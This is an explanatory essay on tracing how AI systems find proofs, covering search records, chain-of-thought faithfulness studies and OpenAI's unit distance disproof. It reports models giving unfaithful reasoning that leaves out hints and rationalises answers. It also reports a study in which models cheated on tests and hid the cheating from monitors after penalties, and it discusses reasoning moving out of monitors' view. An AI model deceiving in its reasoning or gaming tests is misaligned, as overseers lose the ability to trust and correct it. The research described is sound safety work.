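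Each new program is an edit of an older one, so the system can record which program each one came from. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The search program that produced it was 15 edits away from its starting point, and Novikov and colleagues print all the changes together. Comments give reasons for some of them, such as random noise added "to help with exploration". A researcher can test whether the noise helped by removing it and seeing whether the score falls, but that would not show whether the stated reason led the model to add it.

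A family tree of this sort records one parent per program, but AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain other programs, called inspirations, and the decisive trick may come from one of them. Tracing it requires the prompts as well as the tree. Programs are also deleted during the search. FunSearch divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and periodically empties the worse half of the islands, restarting each with a copy of a good program from another island. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a related system that deletes lower-ranked programs when its database is full. These programs are no longer useful to the search, but the record of failed attempts is lost unless they are archived separately.

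In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of four open systems in the style of AlphaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds, but on the mathematical tasks the winning program was typically only about six steps from the starting program. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the winning program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same family had deleted.

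Records this complete also let the researchers test explanations. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they typically recovered about three quarters of its score. So the prompt explains much of the improvement but not the particular program, which was one of many the model could have written. In another test, they took programs from the middle of a run and had a standard optimiser adjust only the numerical constants. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the final result of the whole run. In those cases, an explanation that credited the final result to clever ideas late in the search would probably have been wrong, and nobody could have known that from the winning program alone.

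People's contributions are harder to find in such records. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed while reading one of FunSearch's programs that it treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and this symmetry helped them construct much larger objects of the same type. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Most of that work happened before the final run, so the run's database doesn't record it.

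### One reasoning trace and the attempts behind it

In many recent provers, a language model receives the problem and writes a long reasoning trace followed by a complete proof, without building an explicit search tree. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that such systems have become extremely strong. They cite a score of 99.6% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover on a standard set of competition problems, against 50.8% for their own tree search, which uses far less compute. A trace includes reasons, which a tree does not, but it covers only one attempt, and developers often run many.

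If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts therefore has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Benchmarks commonly count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. By this measure, Reap's final version solves 195 of 244 test problems with 32 searches per problem.

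Keeping only the successful attempts distorts the record of how a model searches. Suppose a model tries induction in 90% of its attempts at a problem and a pairing argument in the other 10%, and that induction works 1% of the time and pairing 20%. Then 0.9% of all attempts are successful inductions and 2% are successful pairings, so 69% of the successful traces use pairing. A reader who sees only those traces would conclude that the model usually tries pairing, although it does so in only 10% of its attempts.

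Selection can also make luck look like insight. If a model tries a different trick in each of a thousand attempts and one works, the surviving trace shows it going straight to the right idea, though the other 999 may have sounded just as confident. Readers need to know at least how many attempts there were and how the reported one was chosen, and a random sample of the failures would be better still. The same applies to whole searches. For some problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch several times to get the best result they reported.

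People who ask how a system found a proof usually also want to know why it succeeded. If it tried a thousand times, that is a large part of the answer, even if the attempts were independent. In that case, the trace of the successful attempt would have been the same without the failed ones, so nothing is missing from the record of that attempt.

In many systems, attempts depend on earlier ones. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a prover that can either start afresh or repair an earlier attempt that Lean rejected. In the simplest version, it picks its starting point at random from the original problem and all its past failures. After a thousand attempts, the next one builds on a chain of only six or seven earlier attempts on average. Those failures shaped the proof, so a log has to include them and show which attempt was a repair of which.

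Lean can't select among proofs written in ordinary prose. *MaxProof* describes how MiniMax's M3 model exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad, using a trained verifier and repeated refinement. Such a verifier is itself a model, so its verdicts belong in the record too. Without them, nobody can tell whether a rejected attempt contained a real mistake or the verifier misjudged it.

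### Teams of agents

A team of agents divides the search among several instances of a model. One instance splits the problem into parts and writes a brief for each. Sub-agents then work on the parts and send back messages or files. Claude's August result on zeta zeros, for example, involved sixty sub-agents.

Suppose a coordinating agent asks a sub-agent to prove a lemma for all *n*. The sub-agent tries several approaches, finds that the lemma fails for *n* = 6 and reports this in one sentence. The coordinator then restricts the lemma to odd *n*, and the proof goes through. The coordinator's trace contains the restriction, but the work that led to it is in the sub-agent's trace, and the sub-agent may never have been told what the lemma was for. Neither agent could give a full account of the search, even with perfect recall of everything it had read and written.

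In Aristotle's pipeline for hard problems, little information passes from the tree search back to the model that plans the proof. The model writes an informal proof, splits it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The tree search then tries to prove them. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved, and it writes new lemmas. The Harmonic Team explain that a lemma can remain unproved because the strategy is unworkable or because the steps are too large, and they instruct the model to consider both. The mark doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it is the same whether the search came within one tactic of a proof or made no progress.

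Reconstructing a search by several agents requires the transcript of every instance, all the messages, and the history of every shared file. If two sub-agents edit the same notes and the coordinator reads them once, only the version history can show whose idea it read. Reconstruction is harder when the agents are different systems. A talk announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences mentions work that combined AlphaEvolve with AlphaProof and Deep Think, Google's reasoning system. Anyone reconstructing that search would have to fit together AlphaEvolve's family of programs, AlphaProof's tree of tactics and Deep Think's written trace, and work out what passed between the systems.

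### Training as part of the route

Even a complete log of everything that happened after the system received the problem can leave out part of how it found the proof, because earlier training shaped its choices. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many problems, and training adjusts its weights to make the choices that led to success more likely. AlphaProof trained this way on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean. When its search found a proof, training raised the probability of each tactic in that proof for the state where it had worked.

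The effect on later searches can be large. Suppose training raises the probability of a useful tactic in some type of state from 2% to 30%. The chance that it appears at least once among six proposals then rises from 11% to 88%. The search procedure and log format are unchanged, but the tactic now appears much more often because of problems the system solved weeks earlier.

Wang and colleagues measured this shift in Reap on 151 problems that the model could solve both before and after reinforcement learning. The average search tree shrank from 2,368 states to 119, and the median from 901 to 3. One of the problems, related to the theorem about odd numbers, was to prove that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n whole numbers. A version from late in training proved it with dozens of algebraic rearrangements and a second induction inside the first. The final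 version used a single induction and far fewer steps.

A search tree with three states records almost no search. Some of the work that search would otherwise do is now encoded in the model's weights, and no log records it. Tactics do some of the rest, because the final version writes longer commands that trigger more computation inside Lean. Better training can therefore make a system's record less informative, and a short search doesn't show that the proof was easy to find.

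A system can also train while it attempts a problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that during the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems, proved some of them, and trained on those proofs until it found a full solution. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning and put the number of variants in the millions. Rute (2024), summarising a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives as examples the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

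For the theorem about odd numbers, a system might first prove the cases up to *n* = 10 and then show that the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). Each success changes the weights a little. When the system returns to the original theorem, it may propose induction first, and the last tree will then show a quick, direct proof. That tree won't include the work on even numbers, even though that practice may be why the system found the proof.

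Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 61.3% of number theory problems from past IMOs with ordinary search and 75.7% with test-time training. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the higher figure took about a thousand times as much computing. Aristotle, which retrains on records of its own attempts at a problem and its lemmas, provides a fairer comparison. The Harmonic Team found that retraining let it solve hard problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same search budget. They also describe "cross-pollination" between lemmas from different proof plans. When this happens, an idea can pass from one part of the search to another through the model's weights, without any message that could be logged.

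FunSearch is easier to study in this respect. Its language model stayed frozen, so whatever the system gained during a run is in programs that people can read. For AlphaProof, a historian would need the variants, the proofs it found for them, and copies of the weights from different times. DeepMind could run the original problem again with each copy to see when it first became solvable. Finding out which variant was responsible would be much harder, because AlphaProof trains on batches of 4,096 examples and each change to the weights is the combined effect of thousands of them. Testing one variant properly would require repeating the training without it.

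## Whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind it

Partway through a problem, a language model may write a reason for its next step, such as "each sum builds on the previous one, so induction looks promising". A tree of tactics doesn't include such reasons. If the stated reason is faithful to the model's computation, readers can learn from it why the model turned to induction, which is much of what people want from an account of a discovery.

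Training gives little assurance that a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers in the right format, regardless of the content of its reasoning. Such a reward trains a model to write whatever text helps it reach correct answers. That text may also accurately record the computation, but the reward doesn't require it to.

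### Planting a hint

An experimenter can test whether a trace reports what influenced the model's answer by adding a hint to a question. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and note the answer, say C. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now answers A, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else in the question has changed. The experimenter then checks whether the trace mentions the hint, and repeats the test over many questions.

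Models answer with some randomness, so the count should exclude switches that would have happened without the hint. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions out of 100, but would have switched on 4 of them anyway. The hint then caused about 36 switches. If 9 traces mention the hint, the rate is 9 in 36, or 25%.

In early work of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) worded prompts to bias a model's answers and found that its explanations did not reveal the real source of the bias. Developers later began training models to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a hint test on two of these models. Among the cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's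 R1 39%, according to *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese science explainer from 科学なるほど新聞.

Claude's traces that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In the traces that left it out, Claude often worked through the options one by one until it arrived at the hinted answer.

The hint test measures faithfulness about only one influence at a time. It can reveal that a trace left out that influence, but not whether the rest of the trace is faithful. A mathematician working on a proof who mentions a lemma in a long prompt may later find it presented as a new idea in the model's trace. If the trace didn't mention the prompt, that would be only weak evidence that the prompt played no part, and it would be better to check the log.

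Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. They asked pairs of questions that must have opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but also answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In the example the paper prints, it answered the first question by comparing the hemispheres the two places are in, but on the second it argued instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

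Either argument might seem sound on its own, but together they suggest that the order of the names biased the model towards answering no and that it then found an argument to fit. The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had the lowest, at 0.04% (2 pairs).

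Claude's 0.04% in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues doesn't contradict its 25% on hints, because the two rates have different denominators. The hint test includes only answers that an outside influence has changed. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, most of which may have involved no strong bias to conceal.

Their numbers also depend heavily on how well-posed the questions are. The rates in earlier versions of the study ran from 3.2% to 19.6% and fell as the researchers filtered out ambiguous pairs. The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, and different facts can legitimately lead to different answers. That could explain some of the unfaithful pairs in which only the facts changed, which make up roughly half of the total. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed.

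### Shortcuts in correct answers to Putnam problems

In the same paper, Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult annual mathematics contest for undergraduates. From a set of 326 problems, they used 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They kept only the solutions with correct final answers, to avoid mistaking ordinary failures for unfaithful reasoning. A language model then identified the steps each written argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about them. The researchers reviewed the solutions it flagged by hand.

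One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly found that *n* = 1 works (for example, *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 give 6 + 6 = 12). For *n* = 2, it tried *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, which gives 14 on the left and 16 on the right. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it found no solutions for any *n* ≥ 2. The final answer, *n* = 1 only, is right, but one failed attempt doesn't rule out solutions for *n* = 2, let alone for every larger *n*.

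The missing argument is short. If there is a solution, dividing out common factors gives one in which no number greater than 1 divides all of *a*, *b* and *c*. For *n* = 2, the contradiction comes from remainders on division by 3. A square leaves 0 or 1, so 4*c*² leaves 0 or 1 and 2*a*² leaves 0 or 2. These remainders must be equal because 4*c*² and 2*a*² differ by 3*b*², so *a* and *c* are multiples of 3. Then 3*b*² is a multiple of 9, so *b* is also a multiple of 3, a contradiction. For *n* ≥ 3, 3*bⁿ* is even, so *b* is even. Then 2*aⁿ* is a multiple of 4, so *a* is even, and 4*cⁿ* is a multiple of 8, so *c* is even too, which is again a contradiction. Claude's trace included none of these steps between the single failed attempt and the general claim.

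For all three developers in the study, shortcuts of this sort were more common in models without extended reasoning, with an overall gap of 17.1 percentage points. Memorised answers can't fully explain the shortcuts, because the researchers confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended. The shortcuts also recurred on particular problems. When the models retried problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, against a baseline of 18.8%.

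Judging a step illogical tests its validity, not whether it faithfully reports how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues argue by contradiction that the illogical steps are also unfaithful. If the trace were faithful, the model would have inferred a claim about every *n* from one failed attempt. But when the researchers showed the strongest models their own steps in a separate conversation, the models classified them as clearly illogical. Something other than the written step therefore probably produced the answer.

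A result in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) is a reason to doubt this inference. Models wrote proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check, and they often made local errors that they rejected when they saw the same step by itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou treat this as instability, meaning that a model's judgement of a step varies with the context. If they are right, Claude may not have registered the flaw while it was writing, and the leap in its trace could be a faithful record of a guess. The words "careful examination" are harder to defend, because either no examination took place or it took place inside the network and the trace omitted it.

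Lean checks the proof but not the reasoning trace that led to it, so the trace behind a verified proof can still contain unjustified steps like Claude's, which Lean would have rejected. A confident sentence at the turning point of a search may be a guess that later work happened to justify.

### Cutting and altering the steps

Other tests keep the question the same and change the reasoning trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted errors into them or reworded them, then checked whether the answer changed.

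Suppose a model has to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99. It writes that there are 50 of them, that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², and that the answer is 2,500. An experimenter can cut the trace after the first statement and make the model answer at once. If it still gives 2,500, it didn't need to write the formula. The experimenter can also change 50 to 49 and see whether the answer becomes 2,401. If the model still answers 2,500, it may have ignored the trace or repaired the error, as with the altered division in the 16/64 exercise. Cutting the trace leaves no error to repair, but it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, since models rarely have to answer partway through their reasoning. A third test is to paraphrase the trace, which shouldn't change the answer if the reasoning depends on what the sentences mean rather than on their exact wording.

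Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, added a measurement inside the network. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the activations at an intermediate layer, as though the network had to choose a token there. After each step of a trace, they measured the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed to the answer once this probability exceeded 0.3, and compared that with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

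Suppose that in a ten-step trace, the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 and the answer first appears in writing at step 8. The two measures agree at steps 1 and 2, before either detects the answer, and at steps 8 to 10, when both detect it. They disagree at steps 3 to 7, so agreement is 50%. Li and colleagues found average agreement of 61.9% across nine open models and seven sets of problems. Agreement varied more between tasks than between models. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on explicit logic puzzles and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. On competition mathematics, the models ranged from 53% to 74%.

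Of the 168,302 mismatches the researchers classified, 58.0% came after the internal signal had stopped changing, while the model kept writing text that looked like deliberation. Most of these steps had almost no effect on the signal. When they replaced the text of such steps with other material, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This measures faithfulness directly but narrowly, because it covers only when the answer forms. The lens also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled early on a wrong one would look undecided. Applying the result to proofs takes some care, because a model asked to prove a theorem is given the conclusion at the start. It could also have high confidence in a lemma long before it has an argument for it, as mathematicians often do, and the written argument that followed would still be useful and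 honest. For proofs, one would want to know when the method formed, but the lens can't track a method the way it tracks an answer, because no single token represents a method.

### Checking each step against a known solution

Even validity is hard to check in ordinary prose. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using generated school-style problems, for which a program has the value of every quantity and how it depends on the others. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder on division by 23. In a correct trace, the marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands. Adding the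 18 ilea gives 39 organs per manatee, which becomes 16, and multiplying by 21 manatees gives 336, which becomes 14.

The program checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that the arithmetic is correct, that each step uses the right quantities, and that the last step gives the required quantity. For example, it rejects a trace that adds manatees to ilea where it should add glands to ilea, even though the sum is still 39 because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands.

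The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. On problems of familiar length, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. At 23 operations, the model still answered 58% correctly, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities, which a person skimming them would probably have missed.

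Puduppully and colleagues say they measured validity, not faithfulness. If a model really did confuse manatees with glands and wrote that down, its trace would be faithful but invalid. Another of their experiments does bear on faithfulness. They trained models on problems paired with worked solutions to unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. Their traces were always about a different problem, so they can't be a record of how the models solved the one they were given.

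When the researchers lightly scrambled the training traces, at a setting of 10%, none of the model's traces passed the check, but its accuracy at 23 operations was 60%, about the same as with clean traces. At a setting of 30%, accuracy fell to 28%. The likely explanation is that a lightly scrambled trace can still carry intermediate results from one step to the next, even though a strict checker rejects it for a single garbled sentence. A model can therefore score zero for validity and still use the text to reach its answer.

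In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and trained models to write a formal proof and then a verdict of true or false. To check these traces, they replayed each tactic in Lean and compared the resulting state with the one the model had written. Correct verdicts did not always come with valid traces. This result also concerns the validity of the traces. A model can guess a true-or-false verdict correctly, which makes the result less surprising.

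A model's answers should match its written reasoning more closely when the task offers no shortcuts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, designed logic puzzles to remove them. The model is given a list of facts and rules and must pick the one conclusion that follows. To make a false option, the puzzle generator builds a complete proof for it and then removes or reverses one randomly chosen assumption. The false options therefore look about as well supported as the true one, so a model has little to go on except the derivation. Each conclusion also has only one derivation, so an auditor can check the written steps against it. The training reward still depends only on the final choice, so it doesn't directly discourage a bad step that leads to the right option.

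### Why a long derivation has to pass through the text

Most of these results concern problems that a model can solve with little or no writing. The earlier argument about depth applies to harder problems, and a rough count shows why a model must do some of the computation for them in its written trace.

Each layer of a network works on the results of the layers below it. If a network has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a derivation, a single run can complete at most 100 steps that depend on one another. Later runs can reuse stored activations from earlier ones, but a layer can use only what lower layers produced, so this reuse doesn't lengthen the chain. Only the token just written passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. A derivation of 5,000 dependent steps therefore needs at least 50 runs, and its intermediate results have to pass through the tokens written between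 runs.

Nwadike and colleagues describe the limit using complexity theory. In their account, a single run of a transformer counts as a threshold circuit of fixed depth, which is a network of simple gates that each switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Some other designs, such as the Mamba family, have the same limit. Letting the model write a fixed number of steps doesn't remove it, because the model must be able to write more steps for harder problems.

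*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, argues that reading models' reasoning traces may work for safety monitoring, for two reasons. Models need to write out their reasoning to complete some tasks, and they tend to do so on others even when they don't need to. The paper describes monitoring that relies on this tendency as "not generally robust", though it may still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. The need to write out reasoning is the stronger reason, and it applies best to the long, difficult work that produces new theorems.

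Some measurements support the view that models need written reasoning to solve long problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on other problems' solutions, which left them no useful text to rely on. These models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% at eleven and 20% at fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Much larger models have a similar limit, but on longer problems. In a 2026 paper listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Woodruff and colleagues estimate that frontier models without a written trace succeed half the time on problems about three minutes long, which is far less work than a research proof takes.

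The same argument applies to the hint experiments. A model can adopt a hinted answer without any reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about tasks for which it needs written reasoning. The argument is weaker for the Putnam results because those problems are hard, but even there, the shortcut appeared where the model hadn't done the long derivation.

Traces have also helped researchers catch cheating. The Japanese explainer describes a 2025 OpenAI study of models that cheated by leaving a test early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the models' actions caught about 60% of the cheating, and one that also read their reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised a model during training for thoughts about cheating, it still cheated, though less, and no longer mentioned the cheating in its written reasoning. In "The case for reasoning transparency",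 an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call the chain of thought a window into an AI's reasoning and urge developers to preserve it.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies only to derivations, and a model can answer some questions without one. Tong and colleagues' deepest problems are versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share. On these problems, models that gave a verdict directly scored up to 50 percentage points higher than models that wrote a proof first. This is probably because the direct models found a shortcut for this narrow family of problems, and the others had more chances to make mistakes in their long traces. Such a shortcut doesn't help a system that has to produce a proof for Lean, but that system can put its intermediate results in the Lean file and leave them out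 of its prose.

The argument requires that information pass through tokens, but the text need not be readable, so a terse private notation would satisfy it. The OpenAI experiment suggests that models mostly write in ordinary language because of how they were trained, and further training can change that. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak therefore calls monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity that might be lost.

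The argument covers how intermediate results get from one run to the next, but not why the model tried one idea before another. That is its largest gap for anyone asking how a system found a proof. Choosing an idea may take very few dependent steps. If a model has written 1, 4, 9, 16 and next writes "these are squares", it may have had to write down the sums, but recognising the pattern fits easily inside one run. The bound is also on depth, not width, so the network can compare the squares with several other patterns in parallel during that run, and the rejected patterns need never appear in the text. Claude's suggestion of a chain of length √*X*, in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, may have been a choice of this kind, made in a few tokens even if pages of calculation led up to it and pages of checking followed.

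A trace may still state a reason for the choice, but the written reason can only have influenced the choice if it came first, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. If a model writes "let's try counting pairs, because the total is symmetric", the words about symmetry came too late to influence the choice. They may describe a real consideration inside the network, or they may be a justification of the sort that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If the remark about symmetry comes first, a researcher who can run the model can test whether it influenced the choice. They would cut the trace just before the idea, then let the model continue 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If the idea appears in 30 continuations with the remark and 28 without it, the remark contributed little, whereas a drop from 30 to 2 would show that the model was relying on it. The test wouldn't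 explain why the model made the remark.

No one can do this with an account given after the work is done, because such an account can't have influenced the search. But it requires the original trace, which developers often edit or withhold.

The bound depends on the network's design. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. If the imaginary network above looped all its 100 layers 20 times, it could complete 2,000 dependent steps in each run, and a derivation of 5,000 steps would need to pass through only two written tokens. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use this technique. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say that Astra reasons less in visible text. In the 2025 position paper,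 OpenAI's chief scientist and other co-authors had asked developers to report that kind of change.

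## What developers release of a model's reasoning

People outside the company that runs a model usually get to read only an altered version of its trace.

Suppose a model has to prove the theorem about odd numbers. In its raw trace, it recalls that the sum is *n*². It pairs the smallest number with the largest, the next smallest with the next largest and so on, so that each pair adds up to 2*n*, but notices that with three numbers the middle one has no partner. So it writes the list a second time, backwards, gets *n* pairs of 2*n*, and halves the total. A second model might summarise this as "I paired the list with its reverse, which works for every *n*". The summary is true, but it leaves out the failed pairing and that the model had the answer before it had a proof. A human editor may then correct slips, reorder the steps, and put "because" between two sentences that were unconnected in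 the original. The company then decides which traces to publish. Summarising, editing and selecting traces can make the proof easier to learn, but they make it harder to tell how the model found it.

OpenAI began withholding raw reasoning traces with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and showed users a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. OpenAI wanted to check the traces for signs of manipulation, so it did not want to train the model to write only acceptable thoughts, and it did not want to show users thoughts without that training. Anthropic showed the full traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but introduced summaries with Claude 4 that May, saying in its documentation that they were meant to prevent misuse. A smaller model summarized only the longest traces, about 5% of the total. The trace of a search for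 a new theorem would almost certainly be among them. Google's Gemini also gave developers summaries in 2025, whereas DeepSeek let users read R1's traces in full.

Competition is a weak reason to withhold the reasoning trace of a famous proof, since rivals could learn little from one trace. Monitoring is a stronger reason, because a company that expects to publish traces has an incentive to train its models to write presentable ones. OpenAI's experiment on cheating showed that such training can hide misbehaviour without ending it. Letting a few outside researchers read the raw trace of an important result would largely avoid both problems. Companies have released substitutes instead. Anthropic printed verbatim excerpts from Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, but its logs for the August result on zeta zeros lack the reasoning. OpenAI published a long rewritten trace for a geometry problem,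 which is the best opportunity so far to see how rewriting changes the evidence.

### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that this number is at most *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* for some constant *C*, which grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, some set of *n* points has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

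Erdős's best examples were square grids. The vectors (8, 1) and (7, 4) both have length √65, and changing signs and swapping coordinates gives 16 vectors of that length. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives every point away from the edge 16 neighbours at distance 1. Since 65 is 5 × 13, multiplying it by another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow, and the gain stays small.

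The disproof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. Points of the square grid correspond to Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers. Larger systems, called number fields, have a degree that measures their size, and in some of them a single ordinary prime splits into as many factors as the degree. If the factors form *d* pairs, choosing one from each pair gives 2*ᵈ* candidate directions. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1.5*ᵈ* of these are usable and the set has *n* = 1,000*ᵈ* points. Then the number of unit distances is roughly *n* to the power 1.06, however large *d* becomes.

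The difficulty is that the factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to an actual number. Ideals fall into classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class always gives an actual number. With enough primes, the candidates greatly outnumber the classes, so some class must contain many of them.

### The three documents

OpenAI released a proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians and a version of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gives the proof and explains how it was produced. An AI system wrote the prompt, the model answered it, and an AI grading pipeline rated the answer very likely correct before any person looked at it closely. After more checking and rewriting with AI help, OpenAI sent a draft to outside mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the company contacted Daniel Litt, Sawin,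 Timothy Gowers and others privately.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter proof, followed by comments from each of the nine authors. The "AI proof" they discuss is an edited version of the model's output. According to a footnote, the model generated the file "in one shot" and people then refined it using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

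The proof paper prints the prompt and the model's final response, which it describes as verbatim, so Smithsonian Magazine's report that OpenAI did not release the model's original output needs qualification. The response, a compressed proof of about two pages, is good evidence of what the model submitted but contains almost nothing about the search for the proof.

OpenAI released *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* as an account of the search. The announcement calls it abridged, but its own abstract calls it a "rewritten summary", which means text may have been added or changed as well as removed. The abstract does not state who or what did the rewriting, or what they left out. The mathematicians apparently read this version or one very close to it, since the passage they quote about number fields matches it word for word.

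### Inside the rewritten trace

The document is more than seventy pages long and written in the first person. It begins with a search for a loophole in the wording of the problem. The next few pages contain attempts at simple constructions, such as adding up arbitrary vectors of length 1, and a review of the known upper bounds. Page 6 has the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look", and the Gaussian integers follow immediately.

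A version of the decisive idea appears only two pages later. If a fixed prime splits completely in fields of high degree, it should give exponentially many directions. With the prime 2, the estimate gives more unit distances than a known theorem allows, and the model writes, "That cannot be right." On page 9, it attributes the problem to the size of the numbers involved. A number field can be placed inside the complex numbers in several ways, called embeddings, and a number that is small in one may be enormous in another, so the set of points would have to be large enough to allow for every embedding. The model returns to the idea on page 28, calling it "a dangerous thought," but gets no further because of much the same concern. In much of the text in between, it looks for directions among the units of number fields, which are integers whose reciprocals are also integers, but it can't show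 that enough small ones exist.

On page 39, a few lines remove the obstacle. In a type of number field called a CM field, a number and its conjugate have the same size in every embedding, so their quotient has length 1 however large the number is. For example, (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². The example field on page 8 already had this property, but the calculation there allowed for the two sizes to differ.

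Three paragraphs after this observation, a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that" describes a CM field where a fixed prime splits into factors that are all actual numbers. From there the text moves towards the final proof. The idea of using many ideals from the same class, which need not be actual numbers themselves, appears on page 43 and is worked out on page 49. From page 51, the plan is to choose the starting field first and the primes afterwards, so that the primes can be as large as necessary without increasing the number of classes. The "decisive inequality" on page 60 shows that the choices outnumber the classes.

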